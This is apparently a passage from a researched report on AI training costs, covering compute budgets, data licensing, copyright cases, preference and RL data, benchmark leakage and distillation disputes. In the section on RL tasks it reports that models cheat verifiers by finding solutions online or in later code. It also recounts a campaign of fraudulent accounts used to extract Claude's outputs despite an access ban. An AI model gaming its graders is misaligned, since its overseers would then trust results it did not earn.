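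Some spending on computing also replaces spending on data. When a developer has a model write a thousand practice answers, or grade them against a lawyer's rubric, the chip time counts as a computing cost, whereas paying people to do the same work would count as spending on labelled data. A developer that replaces annotators with models therefore reports less spending on data and more on computing, even though it may be using more training examples.

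### Which is growing faster

Zhu and Kang expect data to take a growing share of costs, but so far spending on computing has grown too fast for that to show in the totals. Josh You calculates that Anthropic's computing spending has risen about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in late 2026, and that OpenAI's has risen about threefold a year. Data spending at Anthropic would have to quadruple every year to keep its share. Will Depue's forecast for data spending, the largest so far, is more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would mean nearly doubling each year. If data spending doubled each year while Anthropic's computing spending quadrupled, data's share of the two would roughly halve every year.

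Anthropic cannot keep quadrupling its spending for long, but it has already signed contracts for much more computing. According to Rijo, its commitments total about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Sacra adds that about $447.5 billion of this is due before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. That is about as much as Depue expects the whole industry to spend on data in 2030. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. To spend even a tenth as much on data, it would have to pay vendors and other suppliers about $7 billion, Depue's starting estimate for the revenue of all vendors combined.

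These are promises to pay in future, and much of the capacity will serve customers. Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to afford this capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that growth had already slowed by the time the company filed its updated accounts. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic could still owe the money, and computing would make up an even larger share of its costs.

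The expensive short-term contracts are also a reason to doubt Zhu and Kang's assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper. High demand raises the price of computing, as it does lawyers' fees, and a developer that needs more chips than it has ordered must pay whatever suppliers charge. In 2026 that was well above the long-term price.

### What "main spend" can mean

Labelled data may well be the largest expense for a start-up that wants to build a model like one already on the market, the situation Zhu and Kang's marginal cost fits best. That is less likely if the start-up can train on the existing model's answers, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing.

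Computing is by far the main cost for a company that does its own research, whether spending on labelled data is compared with research computing or with the company's total spending. An investor reading Anthropic's accounts should worry far more about the price of chips than about the hourly rate for lawyers who produce labelled data.

A developer can't use either answer to decide where to spend its next million dollars, because a small item in the budget can still hold back the whole project. Epoch AI suspected that OpenAI lacked the data to take GPT-5's post-training further. A developer in that position could gain more by spending a few million dollars on well-made tasks than by spending the same sum on chips. The reverse is true for a developer with more tasks than it has the computing to train on.

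The most useful missing figure is how much one leading developer spends on labelled data in a year, including its own employees' time. Without it, every comparison above depends on a forecast, a discussion of future budgets or a share of an industry estimate. The cost of a final run in 2026 is nearly as important. If Anthropic's final runs cost $3 billion in the first half of the year, they would have exceeded any likely data bill, but if they cost $300 million, data probably cost several times as much. An up-to-date split of computing costs between research and serving customers would narrow the range further. Computing would still cost the company more than data overall, because Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months of 2026 was larger than all its other operating costs combined.

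## The case that scraped text would cost most if its authors were paid

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) argue that paying the writers of scraped text fairly would be the largest cost of making a language model. It is a position paper about what developers should pay, and it does not measure their actual spending.

Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write, from scratch, the training text for each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at very low wages, the writing would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The training cost covers only that one model, not everything a developer spends on research.

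### The estimate worked through for one model

The calculation needs only a writing speed and a wage:

cost = words / (words per minute × 60) × hourly wage

Kandpal and Raffel assume a writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour. That speed is slow for typing, but it leaves no time for research, thought or revision. The wage is about half the US federal minimum.

DeepSeek, for example, reports that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and that the computing for the final run cost $5.6 million. English text has about three-quarters of a word per token, so the training data amounts to roughly 11.1 trillion words. Writing them at 1,800 words an hour would take 6.2 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for about three million people. At $3.85 an hour, their pay would come to $23.7 billion, about 4,300 times the cost of the computing.

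Kandpal and Raffel's own ratio for DeepSeek-V3 is higher, at about 6,000. Counting every token as a whole word gives 5,700, so a different conversion from tokens to words may explain most of the gap. Their ratio for GPT-4 is about 300, probably because GPT-4 cost far more to train.

Careful writing costs much more than $3.85 an hour. According to the paper, the Encyclopaedia Britannica cost $32 million for 40 million words, or 80 cents a word, whereas the main estimate allows about a fifth of a cent. At Britannica's rate, the text for DeepSeek-V3 would cost $8.9 trillion.

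The comparison also depends on which training cost is used, because a developer can use one text collection for several models, as OpenAI did when it built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model. Computing budgets are also much larger than they were in 2024. If Anthropic's collection is about the size of DeepSeek's, the $23.7 billion is more than the company spent on all its computing in the first nine months of 2026 ($18.8 billion), but about a third of what it has contracted to pay in the following twelve months ($69.8 billion). Text would therefore still be a leading developer's largest cost at a professional writer's rate, but not clearly so at $3.85 an hour.

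### Whether authors could charge that much

The cost of writing a text again is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay for it. A law firm's web article on lease renewals may have taken a solicitor eight hours, but no developer would pay eight hours' wages for it when a thousand similar articles exist. A developer facing a $24 billion bill would train on less text, or on more text written by models, rather than pay the full sum.

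Kandpal and Raffel defend their estimate on the grounds that they assumed a very low wage. Some real payments are higher than their estimate. At their rate, a 100,000-word book would cost $214 to write, while Anthropic is paying about $3,000 a book to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. But the owners of those books had a strong legal claim, and most people who write on the web don't have one.

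Any one document also adds almost nothing to a model. Removing the article on lease renewals would take perhaps 2,000 words out of a collection of 11 trillion, and no test could detect the difference. A developer can therefore refuse to pay any single author, even though it could not build the model without all of them. Sharing the proceeds evenly would not give each author much either. If a developer set aside $3.3 billion, which is 10% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and divided it across a collection the size of DeepSeek's, it would pay 22 cents per thousand tokens. The author of a 100,000-word book would receive about $30.

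Kandpal and Raffel accept that there is no good way yet to pay people for training text, and they discuss research that could make fairer payment possible. Authors would at least have more bargaining power if they sold their work together.

Critics can also point out that people wrote the text for other reasons and would have written it without payment from an AI developer. The solicitor wanted clients, and someone who answers a question on a forum wants to help. The paper does not rebut this directly, since its argument is about fairness to people whose work developers profit from.

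People may publish less if they lose the reward they originally published for. Publishers used to supply information to search engines and get readers in return. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes how chatbots have ended this exchange by summarising articles, often without sending the publisher a single click.

These objections make the estimate an unreliable forecast of what developers would pay if the law required them to. It probably understates the unpaid work behind a model.

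### How developers gather text

Scraped text is cheap because programs do nearly all the work. A crawler starts with a list of web addresses, downloads each page and adds its links to the list. Many developers begin with the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away copies of billions of pages. Other programs then remove menus, adverts and page code, and discard spam, pages in unwanted languages and pages of mostly repeated text.

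Developers want as much text as they can get. Anthropic told a California court in September 2026 that it had to collect essentially all publicly available text to train a general-purpose model, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). Music publishers had brought the case, and Anthropic said it had collected song lyrics only as a by-product.

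The next step is to remove duplicates, because a standard lease may appear on hundreds of law firms' sites with small changes, and training on every copy wastes computing. A common method breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compares the sets:

similarity = sequences found in both documents / sequences found in either

If two leases contain 1,000 different sequences between them and share 900, their similarity is 0.9, and the program deletes one of the leases. Comparing every pair of pages in a set of ten billion would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ comparisons. Developers avoid this by reducing each document to a short list of numbers. The program applies, say, 100 different scrambling functions to the document's sequences and keeps the smallest result from each. Two documents with a similarity of 0.9 will match on about 90 of the 100 numbers, and the program can look up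 likely matches in an index.

Developers also train small models to judge quality. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used one to score all 15 trillion tokens of its FineWeb collection for educational value. This took about 6,000 chip-hours, which would cost $12,000 at $2 an hour. Hugging Face then made a smaller collection by discarding 92% of the text.

The whole process costs more than one round of scoring, since developers also pay for storage and for trial runs to test each filter. Even so, Idahl notes in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* that most open projects put the vast majority of their computing into training. He argues that they should put at least 80% into data, because better filtering and synthetic data have reportedly made training six to nine times as efficient. If DeepSeek had followed this advice for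 V3, its data work would have cost about $22 million, four times as much as the $5.6 million final training run. That is $0.0015 per thousand tokens for a dataset of 14.8 trillion tokens.

### What publishers and platforms charge

Some owners of text do get paid. Rob Kelly, who hosts a programme on the media business, has counted 99 AI licensing deals. The sums below come from Kelly, a Wall Street Journal report and, for the discussion site Reddit, the company's 2024 share prospectus.

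| Owner of the text | Buyer | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| The New York Times | Google | $100 million |
| Reddit | Several companies | $203 million over two to three years |

These sums are small compared with the cost of computing. News Corp's $50 million a year from OpenAI equals about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. If all 99 deals paid that much, the total would be just under $5 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026. The money is nearly all profit for the seller, though, because the articles already exist. Kelly thinks the OpenAI deal could earn News Corp more profit than most of its publications.

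Publishers were still signing new deals in late 2026. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that the magazine publisher signed a multi-year deal about a year after Meta made seven such deals with publishers including CNN and Fox News. One of the seven, People Inc., calls its contract "all-you-can-eat", meaning Meta pays a flat fee however much it uses. Anthropic relied for years on the argument that it did not need licences. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it first paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026.

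The total value of licensing deals overstates what developers pay for training text, because much of the money pays for other uses. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 covered training, but by Kelly's count only 40% to 50% now emphasise it. Many of the others let a chatbot look up current articles while it answers a question. Yahoo signed up to a collective licence of this type in November 2026. Payments under it depend on how much of a publisher's text goes into an answer and whether the answer credits the publisher, according to an explanation quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026).

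### The Anthropic settlement

The largest known payment for training text came from a lawsuit. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for training Claude on pirated books. In 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

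According to AP (2026), the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and owners have claimed 91% of them. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* puts the lawyers' share at about $101.5 million, which would leave about $2,900 a book. Authors often have to split this with their publishers. The first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the administrators' website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The rest will follow once Anthropic has finished paying into the fund.

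The $1.5 billion equals about 17% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, but Anthropic pays it only once. It is also compensation for piracy, not a licence fee. Alsup's ruling allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. Under that ruling, a developer can lawfully train on a book by paying only for a copy and the scanning, and the author gets nothing if the copy is second-hand.

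### Whether developers need a licence

US law allows some copying without permission under a rule called fair use. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Alsup is a trial judge, so other courts need not follow his decision.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build a competing research tool. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, sees the ruling as a threat to chatbot developers (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). But unlike a chatbot, Ross's system did not generate text, and it competed more directly with the work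 it had copied, as *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) explained before the hearing. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI is a closer test. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the judge had not yet ruled on fair use in early November 2026. The Times and other news publishers list 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. US law normally sets a minimum of $750 per work, which would come to $8.1 billion if the court counted each one separately. The US government supports OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It accepts that training was probably fair use but argues that fetching web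 pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

A court that agreed with Wikimedia would leave training text free and make developers pay for the articles that chatbots look up, where the licensing money is already going. The parties may also settle first. Kelly expects OpenAI to do so before it goes public, and the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its own case with a commercial deal, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). The law also varies by country. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy text they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the owner has opted out.

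### The price of a thousand tokens

Licences rarely state a price per word, but one can be estimated from a book deal. In 2024 HarperCollins, which News Corp owns, offered its authors a three-year training licence at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author. The table compares that price with others, assuming that a book has 100,000 words, or 133,000 tokens. The lawyer's page is the contract review described earlier, which is about 500 words, or 667 tokens, and takes an hour to write. The hourly rates are $100, the average for Mercor's workers, and $400, which recruiters have advertised for lawyers.

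| Text | Calculation | Price per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled web pages, with as much data work as Idahl recommends | $22 million / 14.8 billion | $0.0015 |
| Printed book, bought for an assumed $20 and scanned | $20 / 133 | $0.15 |
| Book in the Anthropic settlement | $3,000 / 133 | $23 |
| Book under the HarperCollins licence | $5,000 / 133 | $38 |
| Lawyer's one-page answer | $100 to $400 / 0.667 | $150 to $600 |

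Each figure is the payment per thousand tokens. The figure for the scanned book excludes the cost of scanning, and the figure for the lawyer's page excludes the data vendor's margin. News articles may cost about as much as books. If News Corp's archive holds ten million articles of 1,000 tokens each, OpenAI is paying $25 per thousand tokens, though the fee may also cover uses other than training.

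The licensed prices apply only to text that developers chose to buy. At the HarperCollins rate, all 14.8 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $555 billion, which no developer could pay. Kandpal and Raffel's wage comes to $1.60 per thousand tokens, roughly a thousand times the cost of crawling but less than a twentieth of the HarperCollins rate.

A page written by a lawyer costs at least 100,000 times as much per token as crawled text. The lawyer can insist on payment because the page does not exist until a developer orders it, as is true of most labelled data. Owners of existing text get paid mainly when they can sue or withhold something the developer wants. That favours large publishers, which have lawyers to negotiate. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are worse off, because they lack the lawyers that large publishers have and the interest that small ones have in simply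 being found.

The money does not always reach the writers, either. Reddit keeps what it earns from its users' posts. Payments also do not reflect the work involved. An author who spent 2,000 hours on a book covered by the Anthropic settlement will receive at most about $1.50 an hour, less than half the wage that Kandpal and Raffel chose because it was very low.

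## Why labelled data is made to order and not scraped

Developers spend billions of dollars a year on labelled data made to order, and may pay a lawyer $100 or more for one page. They do so partly because the web lacks what they need, partly for legal reasons, and partly because having data that nobody else has is an advantage. The web does have plenty of free legal advice, forums where readers vote on answers, and software projects with their own tests, and developers use some of this as labelled data. They also use records of what their customers do and, according to several US companies, the answers of rivals' models.

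### Comparisons have to match the current model

The two answers in a preference comparison usually come from the model the developer is training, so nobody could have judged them before that version of the model existed.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early open chat model, describes the process. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers from different variants of the model, and rated how much better it was. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of training, it gathered comparisons of the latest version's answers, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta repeated the process six times for the next generation and made the prompts harder as the model improved.

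Old comparisons of a model's answers stop working once the model starts making different mistakes. Suppose an early version of a contract-review model often misses clause 14, which limits the supplier's liability. The lawyer keeps preferring answers that mention the clause, and the reward model learns to score them higher. The next version always finds clause 14 but sometimes proposes wording that no supplier would accept. The lawyer's earlier choices never depended on whether the wording was acceptable, so the reward model might score a good answer at 2.1 and a bad one at 2.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives a predicted 52% chance that the lawyer prefers the good answer.

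Meta measured this loss of accuracy while developing AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's batch. It agreed with them on only 56% to 58% of the October, November and December batches, where guessing would score 50%. A reward model also trained on the later batches reached 74.2% on December's.

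Meta's users and products also changed over those months, so new answers may not explain the whole drop. Meta isolated part of the effect in an experiment with live users. It trained two copies of one model, one on recent conversations with the model's latest version and the other on conversations with older versions. The copy trained on recent conversations did 10.6% better on a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters. But Meta could keep its old comparisons when it added new ones, because the December reward model was as accurate on September's batch as on December's.

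Fresh answers are not always the best training material. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on comparisons of the models' own answers and, separately, on comparisons from an existing public collection. The same grading model judged every comparison, so only the answers differed. The table gives the change in each model's win rate on a standard benchmark, in percentage points.

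| Model | Trained on existing answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, after a first round on existing answers | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to how far each model's training has progressed. A weak model learns more from varied answers that others wrote, and its own answers may be too poor to be worth comparing. Once it has caught up, it learns more from comparisons of its own answers. A small developer can therefore start with a public collection, but a leading one has to keep buying new comparisons. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise for developers that cannot afford constant judging. They can generate one batch of the model's answers before training and mix comparisons of those answers with older data.

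### The web has the results but not the working

US law requires listed companies to publish their important contracts, so many thousands of signed agreements are on the web. But these show only the final terms, and a model that negotiates contracts needs to learn the decisions that led to them. For example, an agreement might limit liability to twelve months' fees without showing that the customer's lawyer first asked for twenty-four, which drafts the supplier rejected, or why the lawyer accepted the lower limit in exchange for a shorter notice period.

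AfterQuery's *Expert Data as the Bottleneck in AI Training* makes the same argument about other professions. A public software project shows the finished code but not the hours an engineer spent ruling out wrong explanations for a bug. Scientific papers leave out most failed experiments, and medical charts record a diagnosis without the alternatives the doctor considered. AfterQuery sells expert data, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The paper also overstates the point a little, because programmers discuss code changes in public and many forum threads follow a problem from first symptom to solution.

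A stronger objection is that a model can sometimes work out the steps for itself. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason through mathematics problems by reinforcement learning (RL), without human demonstrations. It needed only problems with answers that a program could check. AfterQuery replies that R1 improved little on software engineering, where DeepSeek had done much less RL. A mathematical answer takes moments to check, whereas a software task can take hours to attempt and needs tests written by someone who knows how the program should behave.

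A missing grading standard is often a bigger problem than missing steps in the data. If a program can check whether the work is correct, the model can learn the steps by trial and error. No program can do this for contract review, and a law firm's standard for an acceptable liability clause is mostly in its partners' heads and in comments on old drafts.

Those comments are also confidential. A lawyer who published them would breach a duty to the client, and a bank's analysts can't post their working papers. 硅星人Pro reports that financial institutions are reluctant to let AI developers see their operations, so Anthropic sends engineers to work inside individual firms. Some firms agree because they fear that a competitor will use the technology first.

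Chinese data vendors have tried to get round this by buying the internal records of bankrupt companies. One of them, Humanlaya, looks for firms that had about 100 staff at their peak. The emails, chats and business records of such a firm can show how its departments worked together. According to 硅星人Pro, the records show what employees did but seldom fully explain why, so vendors still have to hire people to fill in the reasons and write the grading criteria.

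### Tasks need the right difficulty and a place to practise

In RL, a model learns from the difference between its successful and failed attempts, so a developer needs tasks whose difficulty is set for its particular model. Exam boards set difficulty for people. Many old bar exams are free to download and have questions, model answers and marks, but they are a poor source of RL tasks if a leading model already answers nearly everything correctly.

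The developers and vendors whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time. The chance that a batch of attempts includes at least one success is:

1 − (1 − pass rate)ⁿ

If a model passes a task 2% of the time, eight attempts have only a 15% chance of including a success. The chance rises to 73% with 64 attempts and 92% with 128, but the developer pays for sixteen times as much computing for 128 attempts as for eight. One person suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A task the model never passes may be worth keeping for later, provided a person has solved it without seeing the answer. Otherwise the task may be impossible.

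The verifier must also be hard to cheat. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that models search for the solution online or look at later versions of the code, which contain the fix. Vendors have to revise their verifiers many times to prevent this. Scraped exercises have not been revised in this way, because they were written for students who were expected to work honestly.

The model also needs somewhere to practise. A record of an employee booking a trip shows only one route through the booking system. If the model picks a different flight, the record doesn't contain the next screen or the message saying that the flight is full. A simulated office can show both, and the developer can reset it after every attempt so that emails from one attempt don't turn up in the next. Practising on real websites would be cheaper, but the developer can't reset them, and some owners object. Amazon, for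 example, has blocked most AI agents from its site.

### Published tasks leak

A task on the public web can end up in the next model's pre-training text, together with its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this happened with SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks that developers used to compare their models. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks over as many as 15 turns, and all three could reproduce at least some of the problem descriptions or solutions. Gemini recalled one task in detail from its identification number alone.

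In a task from Django, a widely used web framework, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description did not mention. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the setting existed. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved and that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set because it was worried that they didn't measure ability well. Leaks can also spoil tasks for training. If the model reproduces a memorised solution every time, all its attempts pass and it learns nothing. If it does so only sometimes, RL rewards it for recalling the fix instead of finding the bug. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, although it admits that they take a lot of resources to produce.

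Secrecy also has commercial value, because a public page that every developer can scrape gives none of them an advantage. Vendors can therefore charge much more for an exclusive task. According to Barber and Denain, some developers build tasks themselves, partly so that outsiders cannot see what they are training for. Vendors also sell some datasets to several developers for less, because the buyers share the cost of the experts' time.

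### Votes and code changes as ready-made labels

The closest thing to free preference data comes from forums where readers vote. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, a question may have one answer with forty votes and another with three. A program can pair them and mark the one with more votes as better. A Stanford dataset uses Reddit comments in a similar way.

*Llama 2* shows how much developers once relied on such sets. Of the 2.9 million comparisons Meta listed, 38% came from Stack Exchange (more than a million) and the Reddit collection (about 75,000). Meta began training its reward models on public comparisons while its own annotators were still working. It kept those comparisons in the training data because they did no measurable harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

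But they were a poor substitute for judgments of the model's own answers. Meta tested a public reward model trained largely on Reddit votes. It picked the preferred comment 75.7% of the time on Reddit data, but the more helpful of two Llama 2 answers only 52.8% of the time. Part of the drop occurred because Meta's comparisons were harder, as the two answers were often nearly equally good. Meta's own helpfulness model reached only 63.2% on them, but that was 13 points better than guessing, compared with about 3 points for the model trained on Reddit.

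Votes also measure popularity. A joke can get more votes than a correct answer, and an early comment has more time to collect them than a late one. Few readers of a legal forum could tell whether the advice in the top answer would hold up in court.

Software offers something better, because many public projects include automatic tests. The original SWE-bench took its tasks from 12 open-source projects. For each task, it took a reported bug that a programmer had fixed and restored the code to its state before the fix. The bug report became the prompt and the project's own tests checked the answer, so no one had to write a new task or answer key. The verifier ran tests that had failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. It also ran tests that had passed both times, to check whether the model had broken anything else.

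Many of the tests turned out to be unsuitable for grading, because programmers had written them to check one particular fix. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks in 2024, three to each task, and kept the 500 that became SWE-bench Verified. In a later audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

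| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow, so they reject correct solutions | 35.5% | The tests look for a function with a name that the task never mentions |
| Tests too wide, so they check for work the task did not request | 18.8% | The original change fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole set is probably lower. But even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 would be faulty despite the engineers' review in 2024. Tests can also be too easy to pass. AfterQuery cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which maintainers of such projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. They objected to poor style and fragile design, which the tests did not cover.

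Public code supplies plenty of raw material for tasks but much less of the judgement needed to grade them. The developer still has to pay engineers to check tasks, rewrite their descriptions and repair their tests, and that work is a form of data labelling.

### Users' conversations and work records

Companies with many users have a large private source of labels. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-up, asks for another version or gives up and leaves, that action is some evidence of the answer's quality. These labels also avoid the problem of outdated comparisons, because the users are talking to a current model. The coding tool Cursor builds training tasks from its users' data, according to Barber and Denain.

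Meta tried to do the same with its AI characters. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five reactions: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" emoji, written feedback, and a reply within ten minutes. Only the predictions of a thumbs-up and of a reply were reliable enough to choose training examples. The team found users' reactions too noisy even after heavy filtering, so the main signal was still paid annotators' comparisons of answers, mostly in conversations that users had supplied.

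Users' reactions to a character measure engagement, which is what Meta wanted, but they would be a worse guide to the quality of professional work. The owner of a small firm may give a thumbs-up to a clear, friendly contract review that misses an automatic renewal clause, and discover the mistake only when the agreement renews a year later.

Records of what people do can be more useful than their ratings. 硅星人Pro puts the price in China of one record of a user's actions in an app at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, so 10,000 records would cost 10 million to 30 million yuan, or roughly $1.5 million to $4.4 million. The founder of one profitable app said a friend at DeepSeek had advised him to give up the product and sell the data.

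Although these records are by-products, a complete record of a piece of office work costs about 10,000 yuan ($1,500), as much as many of the tasks that vendors build to order for US developers. App companies can charge this much because developers cannot scrape the records from anywhere else.

Privacy limits the supply further. Nie and colleagues describe automatic checks that remove anything that could identify a person before annotators or training programs see a conversation. That works reasonably well for small talk with a fictional character, but a supplier agreement is harder to clean because removing every name, price and date would also remove much of what a contract reviewer has to check. The user's consent may not be enough, because the document can also contain the supplier's confidential terms. Meta was cautious about this in 2023, when it stated that the demonstrations for *Llama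 2* included no data from its users.

Some buyers leave the legal risk to vendors. In Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on China's data trade, a purchasing manager calls data a grey industry in which vendors act as go-betweens for work on the edge of copyright and privacy law. The article also reports data theft. Its sources are anonymous, but the incentive is clear, since one record can sell for hundreds of dollars.

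### Training on a rival's answers

The cheapest substitute for a lawyer's demonstration may be the output of another company's model. In a process called distillation, a developer can send Claude 10,000 contracts, save the reviews and train its own model to imitate them, using the same supervised fine-tuning as for answers written by people. Each review would probably cost well under a dollar, compared with $100 or more for a page written by a lawyer. The other company's model can also grade answers or create new tasks.

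Leading developers routinely train small, cheap models on the answers of their large ones, a technique called distillation. But their terms of service generally forbid customers to use those answers to build competing models. This ban is contractual, so it binds those who accepted the terms. Whether distillation also breaks copyright or trade-secret law is much less settled.

The dispute over copying from rivals escalated in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the developers had used resellers that spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

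| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding and computer use |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning and grading against rubrics |

The details match the kinds of labelled data that developers otherwise buy. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, reasoning that web pages leave out. It also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect using it as a reward model. MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

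Paying people to write 13 million examples at $100 each, the price Zhu and Kang assume, would have cost MiniMax $1.3 billion, about four times its total spending in the first nine months of 2025. Many of the exchanges were probably single steps in longer tasks, so the realistic cost is lower, but MiniMax still could not have afforded anything close to that much human work.

Anthropic based its accusation on internet addresses, payment details and other records that outsiders cannot check. It also supports limits on chip exports to China and has a commercial interest in weakening competitors. None of the three companies had answered publicly when TechInformed reported the claims.

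Governments then joined the argument. In July, US officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and researchers replied that there was no evidence for this (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). A few days later, Beijing accused US companies of training on Chinese models' answers (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

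On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies jointly warned that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had been extracting capabilities from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's foreign ministry called such accusations unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that US companies use too, said the US claims had no legal basis and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

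The ministry is right that the technique is common and that companies on both sides borrow from each other. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers build products on Chinese open models. The owners of open models publish them for others to build on, usually under a licence that permits it. If Anthropic's account is correct, this case is different because it involved using thousands of false accounts to get round a ban.

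Distillation also has a practical limit. According to Huxiu, Chinese teams could quickly reach 80% to 90% of a leading model's performance by copying its answers, but they could not surpass it by imitation alone. Many had meanwhile neglected to build networks of experts, and they struggled to find good suppliers once US companies tightened access. The developer of the best model has no better model to copy. Other developers can go further by training a model first on copied answers and then on their own tasks, but this requires new tasks and verifiers.

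Buying from a vendor does not guarantee that people made the data. Huxiu reports that some Chinese vendors use large numbers of accounts to collect long chains of reasoning from leading models, tidy them up and sell them at high prices as premium data.

### Which limits are absolute

The need for verdicts on a new model's answers is the only reason that always rules out scraping. Nobody can post a verdict on an answer before the answer exists, and developers train on answers from many versions they never release. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader suggests that a developer can get these verdicts from a model instead of a person, though they may be less reliable than an expert's.

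Developers also can't scrape tasks they want to keep secret. They choose secrecy when the advantage over rivals, or the protection against leaks, is worth the extra price.

The other obstacles only partly prevent scraping. Developers do take labels from forum votes and public code, but their quality is a problem because votes reflect popularity and tests written for one fix can reject other valid ones. Company archives contain the steps and standards of professional work, but confidentiality and privacy law keep most of this material out of reach. Contracts restrict the use of answers from rivals' models, but a company can enforce them only to the extent that it can detect false accounts.

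Without the legal barriers, developers would have far more raw material and would probably order fewer demonstrations. They would still need people to explain undocumented decisions and check that verifiers were fair. Owners would also charge for their archives, as Chinese app companies already do, so the material would cost money, unlike scraped web pages.

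## What human labels add, and whether models can replace them

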